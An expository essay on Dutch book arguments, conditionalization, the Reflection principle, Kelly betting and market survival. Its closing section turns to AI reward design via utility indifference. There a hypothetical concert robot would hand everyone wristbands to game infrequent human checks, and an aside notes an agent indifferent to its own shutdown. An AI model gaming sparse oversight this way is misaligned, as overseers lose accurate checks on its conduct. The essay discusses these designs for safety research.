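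One response is that the agent has misdescribed its evidence. It learned that the stagehand said "not A", which rules out his having said "not C". If he chooses at random when the prize is behind B, conditionalizing on what he said leaves the credence in B at 1/3, and the bets no longer guarantee a loss. Gallow attributes to Lewis the view that the different pieces of evidence an ideally rational agent might receive always exclude one another. That may be true of ideal agents, but an ordinary learner often can't list in advance everything it might be told.

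### Declining the first bet

The barometer agent knows its own plan, so it can foresee the loss. If it buys the two tickets today, it will be 10 cents down whatever happens, but it can apparently keep its money by buying nothing. Isaac Levi suggested an objection along these lines in 1987. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, developed it by treating the bets as a sequence of decisions, in which the agent works out what it would do later before deciding what to do now. On this analysis, the agent refuses to bet today and the bookie makes no money.

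This reply requires the agent to know the bookie's whole strategy before the first trade, and to predict both its later credences and the trade they will lead it to make. In the contest that the theorem describes, the agent only has to post its prices and honour them, and the bookie need not reveal his plans.

Skyrms grants the agent all this foresight but argues that it doesn't help, because the bookie can come back tonight if the barometer has fallen and offer 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The agent will then think this a fair price and sell. But by its present credences, the ticket will be worth 60 cents if the barometer falls, so it now expects that sale to lose it 20 cents. Since it has credence 0.5 that the barometer will fall, it expects to lose 10 cents if it refuses to bet today.

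The agent is therefore choosing between a sure loss of 10 cents and an expected loss of 10 cents. If it declines the first bets, it may come out ahead, since it will keep the 40 cents if the barometer falls and the day stays dry. But the bookie can pay the agent a tiny premium on each trade. Betting today involves more trades than waiting, so the agent earns more premiums by betting today and knowingly picks the sure loss.

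Levi's work also raises the question of whether the bookie would really come back. Skyrms answers that a bookie who started with the agent's credences and conditionalized would value the rain ticket at 60 cents after a fall, so he would gladly buy it for 40, whether or not the agent had bet with him earlier.

The agent could escape by binding itself today to refuse tonight's offer, but Skyrms's model does not allow this. An agent with that much control over its later conduct could also plan to conditionalize. By its present credences, that would be the better policy, because it would reduce the expected loss to zero. Foresight is more useful to an agent that expects its credences to change badly and cannot prevent it.

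### Expecting to change one's mind badly

In 1984, van Fraassen used a similar book to defend a principle he called Reflection. According to this principle, an agent's present credence in H, on the supposition that its credence in H will be r at some later time, should be r. The principle treats the agent's future self as an expert. For example, on the supposition that tomorrow you will be 70 per cent confident of rain, you should be 70 per cent confident of it now.

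In William Talbott's 1991 counterexample to Reflection, a woman ate spaghetti last night. She eats it about one night in ten, and expects that in a year she will have forgotten this dinner and have credence 0.1 that it was spaghetti. Reflection would require her present credence, conditional on her having that later credence, to be 0.1 too. But she remembers the meal, and expecting to forget it gives her no evidence that she ate something else.

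Van Fraassen's bookie can nevertheless make money from her. Talbott makes her nearly certain that she ate spaghetti, but suppose her credence is 0.9, which gives rounder numbers. Suppose she also has credence 0.5 that she will forget, and that her current credence in spaghetti is still 0.9 on the supposition that she will. She pays 90 cents for a $1 ticket on spaghetti, which the bookie will refund if her credence in a year is anything other than 0.1. She pays another 40 cents for a ticket that pays 80 cents if her credence is 0.1. If she forgets, she sells the spaghetti ticket back for 10 cents. She loses 40 cents whether or not she forgets. The bets have the same structure as those against the barometer agent, with "her credence will be 0.1" in place of "the barometer will fall".

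Other cases involve impaired judgment instead of lost memories. In David Christensen's example, a man has just taken a drug that he expects to convince him within the hour that he can fly. Reflection requires him to be confident that, supposing the drug works, he can fly. Maher points out that Reflection would also require you to be sure now that if you became sure after ten drinks that you could drive safely, you would be right. Someone who obeyed the principle in these cases would ignore good evidence that their later beliefs will be unreliable.

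Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgment. He defended the reflection principle again, this time without relying on Dutch books. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, takes the principle to be about learning and other favourable changes of belief, which would exclude changes caused by drink or forgetting.

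### Can one argument survive without the other?

The counterexamples to Reflection also weaken the case for conditionalization because, as Briggs explains in *Distorted Reflection*, people defend both principles with Dutch books that extend over time. If it can be reasonable to violate Reflection, then being open to such a Dutch book does not prove that an agent is irrational, and the barometer agent may have done nothing wrong.

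Christensen accepted the parallel. He compared the later self to a second person, who may reasonably disagree with the first, and rejected Dutch books over time as a test of rationality. Rejecting that test means rejecting the best-known argument for conditionalization.

Christopher Hitchcock looked instead at what the bookie has to know. In the spaghetti case, the bookie may need information that the woman has forgotten, which would break the rule against inside information. But the man who thinks he can fly has forgotten nothing, so the bookie needs no inside information.

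Briggs proposes that the two books reveal different problems. The barometer agent's bets lose money in every possible world. The bets of someone who violates Reflection lose money in every world where she has the credences in question, but not in some worlds where her credences differ. Briggs therefore calls the first agent incoherent and the second merely self-doubting.

Mahtani objected in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that Briggs's test counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. For example, if the man who took the drug will know exactly how confident he has become that he can fly, he fails the test, even though his present doubts are no less sensible. Mahtani's alternative test requires a loss under every interpretation. By that test, the argument for Reflection fails, but it remains undecided whether the argument for conditionalization succeeds.

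Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, rejects this alternative because people bet on particular propositions, not on sentences that might have meant something else. His own objection to van Fraassen's Dutch book is that it requires the bookie to know the agent's later credence. Suppose the woman has forgotten her dinner but the bookie thinks she still remembers it. The bookie doesn't offer to buy back the ticket, so she collects $1 because she did eat spaghetti, and she ends up 50 cents ahead. Her loss is guaranteed only if the bookie can't be wrong about her credences.

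One might reply that the woman knows her own credences and that the bookie should be allowed to know whatever she knows. Rescorla denies that she must know her own credences. His example is a defence attorney who is confident that his client is guilty but has convinced himself that he isn't confident of this.

Lewis's book also assumes that nobody makes a mistake. If the barometer falls but the agent and the bookie both misread it as steady, the bookie doesn't buy the rain ticket back, and the agent gains 50 cents if it rains. Rescorla avoids this assumption in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*. His bookie makes tonight's offer whatever the barometer seems to show, on the condition that the parties cancel the sale if the barometer turns out not to have fallen.

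If the agent believes the barometer fell, it considers 40 cents a fair price. If it is certain the barometer didn't fall, it expects the parties to cancel the sale, so it doesn't object to the price either. It therefore sells in both cases. If the barometer did fall, the agent loses 20 cents on the rain ticket and gains 10 on the barometer ticket. If the barometer didn't fall, the agent gets its refund, the parties cancel the sale, and the agent loses the 10 cents it paid for the barometer ticket. Either way, it loses 10 cents overall, even when everyone is mistaken about the evidence.

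The converse also holds, so under these conditions conditionalization is the only rule that avoids a sure loss. Rescorla (2025) proved corresponding results for evidence that initially had probability 0, again without assuming that the evidence is true.

The converse protects any coherent agent that conditionalizes, including one that violates Reflection. Suppose that in a year the woman becomes certain that her credence in the spaghetti is 0.1. When she conditionalizes on this, her credence stays at 0.9, because that was her credence on the supposition that she would forget. She is now wrong about her own credence, but she turns down the bookie's 10 cents and avoids the sure loss. Rescorla admits that this is a strange way to learn something. He also grants that the book may work against agents for whom mistakes about their own credences are impossible, but he thinks no such agents exist.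 Van Fraassen (2023) replies in *Reflection and conditionalization* that Rescorla has weakened both the concept of a sure loss and the conditions on agents' self-knowledge.

Rescorla's result shows that violating Reflection is not enough to expose an agent to a sure loss. It doesn't protect people who really will forget, or really will believe they can fly, because they will not be conditionalizing. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, credits Talbott with seeing that in all the counterexamples to Reflection, the agent expects to violate conditionalization. Pettigrew likewise blames the way such an agent updates, not its present credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the bookie's strategy works against violators of Reflection whatever credences they come to have, and whether or not they have an updating rule. But that assumes the bookie can tell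 what their credences are, an assumption Rescorla rejects.

Changing her present credences to satisfy Reflection would be a bad way for the woman to protect herself, and she would do better to write down what she had for dinner. Skyrms and Maher agree that rationality does not require coherence at all costs. Skyrms sees no reason for Ulysses to become confident now of sailing safely past the Sirens just to match his later confidence. Declining today's bets would not be enough to protect the woman either, since the bookie can return in a year and offer 10 cents for a ticket she now values at 90.

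## Can an agent with coherent but unusual credences be led into losing bets?

Coherent credences and conditionalization protect an agent from a sure loss, but they don't stop it from taking bets that lose on average. Suppose a standard agent has credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads. An unusual agent has credence 0.8 in heads and 0.2 in tails, which also obey the axioms. If the standard agent offers to sell a ticket for 65 cents that pays $1 if the coin lands heads, both want the trade. The buyer thinks the ticket is worth 80 cents and the seller thinks it is worth 50, so each expects to gain 15 cents. The unusual agent's expected loss is 15 cents by the standard agent's credences.

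The bookie can't turn this into a sure loss. For any finite set of bets that the unusual agent accepts, 0.8 times its result on heads plus 0.2 times its result on tails must be at least zero. So if it could lose $1 on tails, it must gain at least 25 cents on heads. On a fair coin that is a bad bet, and the axioms don't limit the stakes. Repetition also makes a loss very likely. If the agent buys a hundred tickets at 65 cents, one per toss, it comes out ahead only if the coin lands heads at least 66 times, which has a probability below one in a thousand.

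Two different agents could have these credences. One wrongly believes that the coin is biased towards heads, but bets sensibly given that belief. The other agrees that the chance of heads is 0.5 but has credence 0.8 anyway. It violates David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which an agent's credence in a proposition, supposing that its chance is r, should be r. Pettigrew argued in 2020 that anyone who violates this principle will accept bets with an expected loss whatever the chances are. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that an expected loss is a less clear sign of irrationality than a sure loss, and that there are no definite conditions for settling bets about chances. Still, the second agent's bets are bad given its own opinion of the chances. The first agent has no such conflict, so a critic has to show that it is wrong about the coin.

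### How fast the money goes

If the first agent values every dollar equally and can bet at even odds, it will stake everything it owns on each toss and lose it all the first time the coin lands tails. A more cautious gambler would keep something back. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out how a gambler with some information about the results can make his money grow as fast as possible over many bets. Under what is now called the Kelly rule, the gambler divides all his current wealth among the possible outcomes in proportion to his credences before each bet.

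With $1,000, the unusual agent puts $800 on heads and $200 on tails. The $200 on tails cancels $200 of the bet on heads, so this amounts to betting $600 on heads and keeping $400. At even odds, it has $1,600 after heads and $400 after tails. One head and one tail, in either order, multiply its wealth by 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64, which is a factor of 0.8 per toss. After 20 tosses with ten heads, it has $11.53 left. It comes out ahead only if there are at least 14 heads, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. By its own credences, it expects about 16 heads, which would turn the $1,000 into about $47,000.

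Unlike the 65-cent ticket, these even-odds bets on a fair coin have no expected loss in dollars, so the agent's average wealth over all possible sequences of tosses stays at $1,000. Most sequences leave the agent with very little, but rare runs of heads keep the average up. Twenty heads in a row, for example, would leave the agent with about $12 million.

The rate of loss depends on how far the agent's credences are from the true probabilities. The usual measure is relative entropy. For each outcome, we divide the true probability by the agent's credence and take the logarithm, then average the results using the true probabilities. For the unusual agent and a fair coin, with logarithms to base 2, this gives:

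½ log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.8) + ½ log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.32

The agent's wealth shrinks by a factor of 2 to the power 0.32 on a typical toss, and 1 ÷ 2^0.32 is 0.8.

Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025), in *A resource theory of gambling*, give the general formula. The bookie's odds also imply probabilities, and these have their own relative entropy from the truth. In the long run, a Kelly bettor's wealth is multiplied on each bet by 2 to the power of

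(relative entropy of the odds) − (relative entropy of the bettor's credences)

Even odds are right for a fair coin, so the first term was zero. If the coin actually lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the agent's 0.8 is still wrong, but it is closer to the truth than the 0.5 implied by the odds, so the agent's wealth grows by about 5.6 per cent a toss. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023), which applies Kelly's model to biology, explains that gamblers make money if they know the winning probabilities better than the bookie does.

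Caution also reduces the agent's losses. Kelly's rule suits an agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth, and the economist Paul Samuelson criticised it for ignoring other attitudes to risk. Arcos and colleagues show that more risk-averse agents should split their money according to a mixture of their credences and the odds. With one such mixture, the unusual agent would put two-thirds of its money on heads and one-third on tails. After 20 tosses with ten heads, it would have 31 per cent of its money left instead of 1 per cent. An agent that splits its money exactly in line with the odds never loses anything, whatever its credences.

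The losses alone don't show that the credences are at fault. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (Sharma, 2026) proves a similar result for investors who trade continuously. The growth an investor gives up by choosing a suboptimal portfolio equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those that would have made the portfolio optimal. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows the coin is fair but carelessly splits its money 80/20 loses exactly as fast as one that has credence 0.8.

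### What learning changes

The unusual agent described so far never learns anything from the tosses. If it is certain that heads has a chance of 0.8 on every toss, it will remain certain even after seeing five hundred tails in a thousand tosses, and conditionalization does not require it to change its view.

Suppose the agent instead has credence 0.1 that the coin is fair and 0.9 that it lands heads 80 per cent of the time. It updates by conditionalization and bets by the Kelly rule. At even odds, each toss multiplies its wealth by twice the credence it had in the result. The product of these credences is its original credence in the whole sequence, so n tosses multiply its wealth by 2ⁿ times that credence.

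Any particular sequence of n tosses of a fair coin has probability 1/2ⁿ. Since the agent has credence 0.1 that the coin is fair, its credence in the sequence is at least 0.1 × 1/2ⁿ. Its wealth therefore never falls below a tenth of its starting wealth, however many times it bets and however the coin lands. After 20 tosses with ten heads, an agent that started with $1,000 has about $110, while the one that never learned has $11.53. The learning agent's credence that the coin is fair has risen to about 0.91, so it will lose little more.

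In general, if the agent's prior (its credences before seeing the evidence) gives weight w to the true hypothesis, the agent keeps at least a fraction w of what it would have had if it had known the truth from the start. When the odds are exactly right, someone who knows the truth neither gains nor loses, so the agent keeps at least a fraction w of its original wealth. This rules out ruin in the long run, but the agent can still lose most of its money early on, as it did here.

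An agent can also do fairly well without giving any weight to the exact truth. Suppose it spreads its credence evenly over every possible bias from 0 to 1. Its credence that the chance of heads is exactly 0.5 is zero, so the guarantee gives it no protection. But the agent gives plenty of weight to biases close to 0.5. After 20 tosses with ten heads, it has 27 per cent of its money left, and after 100 tosses with fifty heads, it has 12 per cent. Its wealth has no lower limit above zero, but it falls more and more slowly.

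Learning only helps an agent that interprets its evidence correctly. Catonini and Lanzani (2022), in *A Dutch-book trap for misspecification*, study agents that update by Bayes' rule but are wrong about how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. These agents are generally safe from sure losses, unless they think a hypothesis is possible after seeing evidence that would be impossible if it were true. But a bookie can offer them bets that have an expected loss whichever hypothesis is true.

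One of their applications is a version of the Monty Hall game. In a simple case, a prize is behind one of three doors, and a contestant draws one of the doors by lot. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens an empty door from the other two. The contestant now gives credence 1/2 to each remaining door, because she assumes that the host opened a door at random and happened to find nothing. She will therefore pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the prize is behind her door. But wherever the prize is, she had one chance in three of drawing that door, and the host's choice of an empty door doesn't change this. The ticket is worth about 33 cents on average, so her expected loss is about 12 cents.

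The contestant's expected loss is harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion than the coin agent's, because she loses on average whatever anyone believes about where the prize is. By contrast, an agent that is unsure whether the coin is fair or biased, and understands what each hypothesis predicts, will profit from its bets if the coin is biased. Catonini and Lanzani prove that no bookie can construct bets like the contestant's against an agent that uses the correct probabilities for the evidence, so long as all its beliefs come from a single prior of a suitably general kind. They also show that a bookie can construct such bets without perfect knowledge of how the evidence arises, if his errors are small enough compared with the gap between his beliefs and the agent's.

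### Credences of exactly 0 or 1

An agent with credence 0 in a hypothesis, and in everything that would lead it to that hypothesis, can't learn that the hypothesis is true. Conditionalization multiplies and rescales credences, so a credence of 0 stays at 0. Such an agent will also accept bets that it can lose but not win, like the promise in the introduction to pay $1 if it rains, made for nothing in return.

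In the 1950s, Abner Shimony proposed a stronger standard of coherence that excludes such bets. John Kemeny put forward the same idea under the name "strict fairness", according to *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events* (Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna, 2018). An agent is strictly coherent if every set of bets at its prices that could lose it money could also win it some. In the ordinary finite case, this means obeying the axioms and giving every possibility a credence above 0. Philosophers call the second requirement regularity.

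A credence of zero can be hard to spot when it is only implied by other credences. In *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), Pettigrew considers someone who has credence 0.5 that tomorrow will be rainy, credence 0.5 that it will be rainy and hot, and no other opinions about the weather. Neither credence is zero, but together they imply credence zero in a rainy day that isn't hot. She will sell a $10 ticket on rain for $5 and buy a $10 ticket on rain and heat for $5. She breaks even if tomorrow is dry or if it is rainy and hot, but loses $10 if it is rainy and not hot. Pettigrew proves that anyone whose credences can't be extended to regular ones is open to a set of bets that can lose money but can't make any.

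One might reply that the agent is indifferent to these bets, so it could simply refuse any bet that can't win. But this rule is easy to get around. If the bookie offers one cent, the agent with credence 0 in rain expects to gain a cent by promising to pay $1 million if it rains. The bet now has a possible gain, so it no longer counts against strict coherence, but it is much worse. By a standard credence of 0.6 in rain, it has an expected loss of about $600,000. An agent with credence 0.001 in rain would have demanded at least $1,000 for the same promise. (An agent that doesn't care what happens if someone shuts it down might make such promises about its own shutdown, though for a different reason.)

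Despite this danger, many philosophers reject strict coherence as a requirement of rationality, partly because there may be too many possibilities for an agent to give each one positive credence. An agent can't have credence above 1/10 in more than nine mutually exclusive possibilities, or above 1/100 in more than ninety-nine. By the same reasoning, it can give positive credence to no more possibilities than would fit in an infinite numbered list. A dart can land on more points than that. Some writers would give each point an infinitesimal credence, which is above zero but smaller than every positive fraction. But if the set of possibilities is large enough, even infinitesimals don't allow an agent to give every possibility positive credence.

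Strict coherence also fits awkwardly with learning. When an agent sees the coin land heads and conditionalizes on this, its credence in heads becomes 1 and its credence in tails becomes 0. A defender can say that tails is no longer possible given the agent's evidence. But this reply depends on which possibilities count, and Pettigrew leaves this open. Regularity could concern every logical possibility, or only those the agent's evidence leaves open, in which case it would demand far less.

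A weaker precaution may be enough. The agent that spread its credence over every bias had credence 0 in the exact truth and still learned, because it gave weight to nearby hypotheses. A zero is most dangerous when it covers a whole range of outcomes that the evidence leaves open, as credence 0 in rain does.

### A book against two people

In 1991, David Christensen showed that a bookie can make a sure profit from two people just because they disagree. The bookie buys a $1 ticket on heads from the standard agent for 51 cents and sells one to the unusual agent for 79 cents. Each agent expects to gain a cent. If the coin lands heads, the bookie collects $1 from the standard agent and pays it to the unusual agent. If it lands tails, neither ticket pays. Either way, the two agents together lose 28 cents, the difference between the two prices.

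The third party only has to know the two prices and needs no view about the coin. If the agents share a bank account, as in Miller's example of a married couple who disagree about the weather, both are certain to end up poorer. Christensen did not think that such a Dutch book reveals a defect in either person, since they may have started from different but reasonable priors. His comparison between a person's later self and a second person relies on this point.

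Miller accepts the comparison but draws a different conclusion. He borrows a term from computer science, where a "Byzantine" fault makes a component send arbitrary values to the rest of a system. Unless the system can detect and correct the fault, its parts fail to agree. Miller compares this with two friends who add up the same restaurant bill and get different totals, with no third person to check. He argues that ordinary Dutch books, Dutch books that extend over time and disagreements between equals all come from uncorrected faults of this kind. If he is right, there is no principled reason to say that an ideally rational agent must avoid only ordinary Dutch books. But he adds that ideal agents do not set the standard for human beings.

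The restaurant bill has one correct total, so at least one of the friends has made an arithmetic mistake, whereas the coin agents need not have reasoned badly, because they differ only in their priors and the axioms allow many priors. The two-person book is also a poor test of who is wrong. If the standard agent raised its credence in heads to 0.8, the third party could no longer profit from the difference, but the pair would be further from the truth. A standard bettor could then sell both of them heads tickets at 79 cents, and the buyers' expected loss would be 29 cents per ticket.

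Agents who disagree can both expect to gain by trading directly with each other. The standard agent could have sold its ticket to the unusual one for 65 cents. Each would have expected to gain 15 cents instead of one cent, and they would have kept the 28 cents between them. The pair was certain to lose money only because they traded through someone who bought at one price and sold at a higher one.

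### Do mistaken traders go broke?

If the two agents keep trading with each other, the unusual one tends to lose its money to the standard one. Suppose each has $500 and follows the Kelly rule, and everyone who bets on the right side shares the whole pool. The standard agent puts $250 on each side, and the unusual agent puts $400 on heads and $100 on tails. Heads then has $650 of the $1,000 pool, so a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 65 cents. The unusual agent ends the first toss with $615 if the coin lands heads and $286 if it lands tails. After 20 tosses with ten heads, it has about $11.

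In this small market, the agents' shares of the wealth change in the same way as a Bayesian's credences in two hypotheses. The price is the wealth-weighted average of the agents' credences, and it moves towards the credence of whoever predicts better. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) describes a more general advantage of using the true probabilities. If a bettor uses them to maximise the growth of his wealth, the ratio of his wealth to that of anyone who bets suboptimally at the same odds goes to infinity with probability 1.

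Real traders also choose how much to save and how much risk to take, and their trades change the prices. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who misjudge prices lose money. But in 1992, Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that when saving rates are fixed, a trader whose beliefs are true but whose attitude to risk leads him away from the Kelly rule can lose out to a mistaken trader whose bets happen to be closer to it.

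In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni reached a result more favourable to accurate traders by letting traders choose how much to save. He assumed that they are equally patient and that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every event that matters to them. Under these conditions, if some traders eventually predict accurately, the share of wealth held by those who don't shrinks towards zero. Attitudes to risk then don't affect which traders survive.

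Blume and Easley extended this in 2006 to complete markets in which the total amount of goods stays within fixed limits. Survival depends on how patient traders are and how far their beliefs are from the truth, measured by relative entropy, so greater patience can make up for less accurate beliefs. Suppose each trader values consumption one toss later at some fraction of its value now. The unusual agent's credences affect its survival as much as multiplying its fraction by 0.8 would, so it will outlast an accurate trader whose fraction is less than 0.8 times its own. If its fraction is 0.95 and the accurate trader's is 0.75, the unusual agent ends up with nearly everything.

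When markets are incomplete, mistaken traders can survive without being more patient than accurate ones. If people can't bet directly on what they disagree about, an error that makes someone save more may leave him richer. Jaroslav Borovička showed in 2020 that the same can happen in complete markets. Standard models treat dislike of risk and the wish to spread consumption evenly over time as one attitude, but he studied agents for whom they are separate. Depending on these preferences, an accurate and a mistaken trader may both survive, or the mistaken one may end up with nearly all the wealth.

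Even when mistaken traders lose out, they can do so slowly. An agent that has credence 0.52 in heads and bets by the Kelly rule loses only about 0.08 per cent of its wealth on a typical toss of a fair coin, so it needs about 870 tosses to lose half its money. Hongjun Yan found in 2008 that, with realistic figures for investors, a market could take hundreds of years to eliminate mistaken traders. A trader's presence in a market is therefore weak evidence that its credences are accurate.

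### Treating an offer as evidence

An agent may avoid some losing bets by asking why someone wants to make them. Suppose the unusual agent suspects that the bookie has already seen how the coin landed. The bookie would sell a heads ticket for 65 cents unless he had seen heads, so the offer is evidence for tails. If the agent thinks it 50 per cent likely that he looked, its credence in heads falls from 0.8 to about 0.67, and it still buys the ticket. At 60 per cent, its credence falls to about 0.62, and it refuses.

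Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey developed this idea into what economists call the no-trade theorem in 1982. Suppose traders have already made every exchange that would benefit them all, and then receive private information. Suppose also that they dislike risk or are neutral towards it, and agree about how likely each piece of information would be in each state of the world. If it is then common knowledge that everyone accepts a further trade, nobody can expect to gain from it. (Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.)

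The reason is easiest to see with two people who care only about money and started with the same credences. If they agree to a bet, each expects to gain, given their own information. Their agreement is common knowledge, so each must expect a gain in every situation that could have led to it. Both should then expect a gain on average across those situations, weighted by their original credences. But whatever one wins, the other loses, so these averages must sum to zero. At least one person has failed to take account of what they could learn from the other's willingness to bet.

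The theorem gives no protection against the 65-cent ticket. The two coin agents disagreed before either had any private information, so they still had a bet to make. Neither can infer anything from the other's willingness to bet, because their different priors can explain it. Stephen Morris showed in 1994 what can cause further trade once people have made all the bets their priors support. In the two-person version that Catonini and Lanzani describe, both people can expect to gain from another trade only if they disagree about how likely the evidence is in each state. The Monty Hall contestant and a bookie who understands the host's rule disagree in this way.

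People who started with the same credences can also protect themselves from a third party by sharing their opinions. Catonini and Lanzani cite a 2015 result by Chen and colleagues that, when such people have learned different things, the group is safe from a Dutch book if and only if its members' new credences are common knowledge. They can remove the opportunity for a Dutch book by comparing credences until they agree. People who started with different credences may still disagree after comparing them.

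The unusual agent could go further and treat the seller's credence as evidence, even though the seller has seen nothing special, because it might suspect that the seller is a better judge of coins. Suppose it averages the seller's 0.5 and its own 0.8, weighting each by how likely it thinks that credence is to be right. It will then refuse the ticket at 65 cents only if it thinks the seller is more likely to be right than it is.

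## Is indifference to an outcome the same as disbelief in it?

An agent that pays 65 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads may overestimate the chance of heads, or it may know the coin is fair and care more about money when it lands heads. Changing what an agent values can therefore make it bet as if it had false beliefs. In the extreme case, an agent that is completely indifferent to an outcome can bet as if it were certain the outcome won't happen. A bookie can sell the same bets to an agent with unusual values as to one with false beliefs, even though the first isn't mistaken about the world.

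### Doubling the odds or doubling the utilities

Stuart Armstrong derived this result in *Utility vs Probability*. He wanted to make an AI act on a false probability without giving it a false belief, which he feared might not be stable. Suppose the agent can't affect an event X and must choose between two actions. Let D(X) be the amount by which the first action beats the second, in expected utility, if X happens, and let D(not-X) be the same quantity if it doesn't. The first action's overall advantage is

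P(X) × D(X) + P(not-X) × D(not-X)

If we double an agent's odds on X, we double the X term of its expected utility and then divide both terms by 2P(X) + P(not-X), so that the probabilities sum to 1. If we leave its credences alone and double all its utilities in worlds where X happens, we also double the X term, but we don't divide. Dividing every option's expected utility by the same positive number doesn't change how the options rank, so the agent makes the same choices either way.

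For example, suppose an agent has credence 1/2 in X. Doubling its odds from 1:1 to 2:1 raises its credence to 2/3, so the most it will pay for a ticket that pays $1 if X is true rises from 50 cents to about 67. If we instead double its utilities in the outcomes where X is true, buying the ticket for x dollars is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x, which is zero when x is 2/3. At 60 cents, the agent with the raised credence expects to gain 6.7 cents and the agent with doubled utilities expects to gain the equivalent of 10, so both buy. A standard bettor with credence 1/2 who sells them the ticket expects to make 10 cents from each.

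*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two philanthropists, April and Autumn, who switch their donations from malaria prevention to AI safety research. April has come to think that the research has a 10 per cent chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks the chance is only 0.001 per cent, but her moral views have changed, and she now thinks success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. For both, the expected value is a billion lives saved, so they make the same donations. An observer who saw only the donations couldn't tell whose beliefs had changed and whose values had.

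The substitution doesn't always work in reverse. As a comment on *Utility vs Probability* points out, if two utility functions favour different actions in the same possible world, no change of credence can make up for the difference, unless the agent gives that world zero credence. Suppose an agent wants more money if a coin lands tails but less money if it lands heads. It will accept a deal that costs it $1 on heads and one cent on tails, because by its own utility function it gains on average. The deal loses money either way, so no coherent agent that wants money in both outcomes would accept it, whatever its credence in heads.

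### Acting as if an event were impossible

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, study what happens when the utilities in some worlds are all the same instead of doubled. They consider an event Z that is unriggable, meaning that the agent's choices can't change its probability. The agent originally maximises a reward R. Its designers replace R with a new reward that equals some constant c whenever Z happens and equals R otherwise. If Z has probability q, the expected reward of a plan is now

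q × c + (1 − q) × (expected R if Z doesn't happen)

The agent can't change q or c, so it chooses the plan with the highest expected R in the worlds without Z. An agent that thought Z impossible would choose the same plan, but the indifferent agent knows that Z can happen and may even think it very likely, as long as q is less than 1. This is their Theorem 13, and they call the behaviour effective disbelief.

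One example is a robot that hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. It also loses a point whenever it asks for identification, and another whenever a human check shows that it made the wrong decision about a wristband. Humans check only one person in a hundred, so the robot scores highest by giving everyone a wristband, which lets it sell more drinks.

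The designers can prevent this by making the reward zero whenever no human checks. The robot then plans as if a human will check everyone. It thinks someone who looks under 18 has a one in three chance of being old enough. If a check is certain, giving that person a wristband has an expected reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, while withholding it has an expected reward of zero. The robot therefore withholds the wristband, even though it knows that 99 per cent of its decisions will go unchecked.

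### Giving up $99 on heads for $1 on tails

Armstrong and O'Rourke explain effective disbelief with a coin. An agent that is certain the coin will land tails will bet against heads at any odds. So will an agent that knows the coin is fair but gets the same reward whatever happens on heads. Suppose a bookie proposes that the agent pay him $99 if the coin lands heads and receive $1 if it lands tails. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility where the agent cares about money, the results are:

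| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, by standard credences | −$99 | +$1 | −$49 |
| Utility, agent certain of tails | −99 | +1 | +1 (by its own credences) |
| Utility, agent indifferent on heads | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |

Both agents accept, and the bookie expects to make $49 from each. If the coin lands heads, both agents lose $99. The agent that was certain of tails wanted to keep that money, but the indifferent agent doesn't care about losing it.

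The bookie arguably still exploits the indifferent agent. He needs no skill or inside information, and he can make the stakes as large as he likes. If the agent is managing someone else's money, that person bears the loss.

But the agent isn't exploitable in decision theorists' usual sense. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, counts an agent as exploitable if a series of trades can lead it to a guaranteed loss of something it values. The indifferent agent never accepts a set of bets that loses money on tails, so the bookie can't even guarantee it a loss in dollars. People make similar trades without seeming foolish. A man with no heirs may buy an annuity, which pays him an income for life and leaves nothing behind. He gives up money if he dies early, when he would have no use for it, and gets more if he lives long.

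The second reading seems right as long as we judge the trade by the agent's own values, but the agent still gets a poor price. A bookie with standard credences would break even by paying $99 on tails in return for $99 on heads, so competition between bookies should push the agent's winnings well above $1. The agent accepts $1 only because it is better than nothing, and almost all the gains from the trade go to the bookie.

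The answer also depends on how far the indifference extends. Armstrong and O'Rourke define rewards over complete histories, so an agent that is indifferent to heads doesn't care about anything that happens after heads. An agent that cared now about paying next week's rent would refuse the bet, because it would still need the $99 after heads. Strict coherence wouldn't stop the indifferent agent from betting, because its credence in heads is already above zero, at 0.5.

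### When the agent can affect the event

The equivalence between false beliefs and altered utilities no longer holds if the agent can change the probability of the event. It then matters where we put zero on the utility scale, which made no difference when the agent couldn't affect the probability.

Suppose an agent has $100 and values each dollar equally, and we then double its utilities on heads. If we set zero utility at having no money, its $100 is worth 100 units on tails and 200 on heads, so it will pay to make heads more likely. If we set zero at $100, its $100 is worth 0 units in either outcome, so it has no reason to interfere with the coin. If we set zero at $200, its $100 is worth −100 units on tails and −200 on heads, so it will pay to prevent heads. In all three cases, it will pay up to 67 cents for a small ticket on heads when it can't affect the coin.

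The constant in effective disbelief raises the same problem. Suppose the indifferent agent has $100 and somebody offers, for $1, to swap the fair coin for one that always lands tails. An agent certain of tails would have no reason to pay. If the indifferent agent's constant utility on heads is zero, the swap raises its expected utility from 50 to 99, so it pays. If the constant is 500, the agent would rather buy a coin that always lands heads. A bookie who can offer to change the coin as well as take bets on it can therefore tell the two agents apart.

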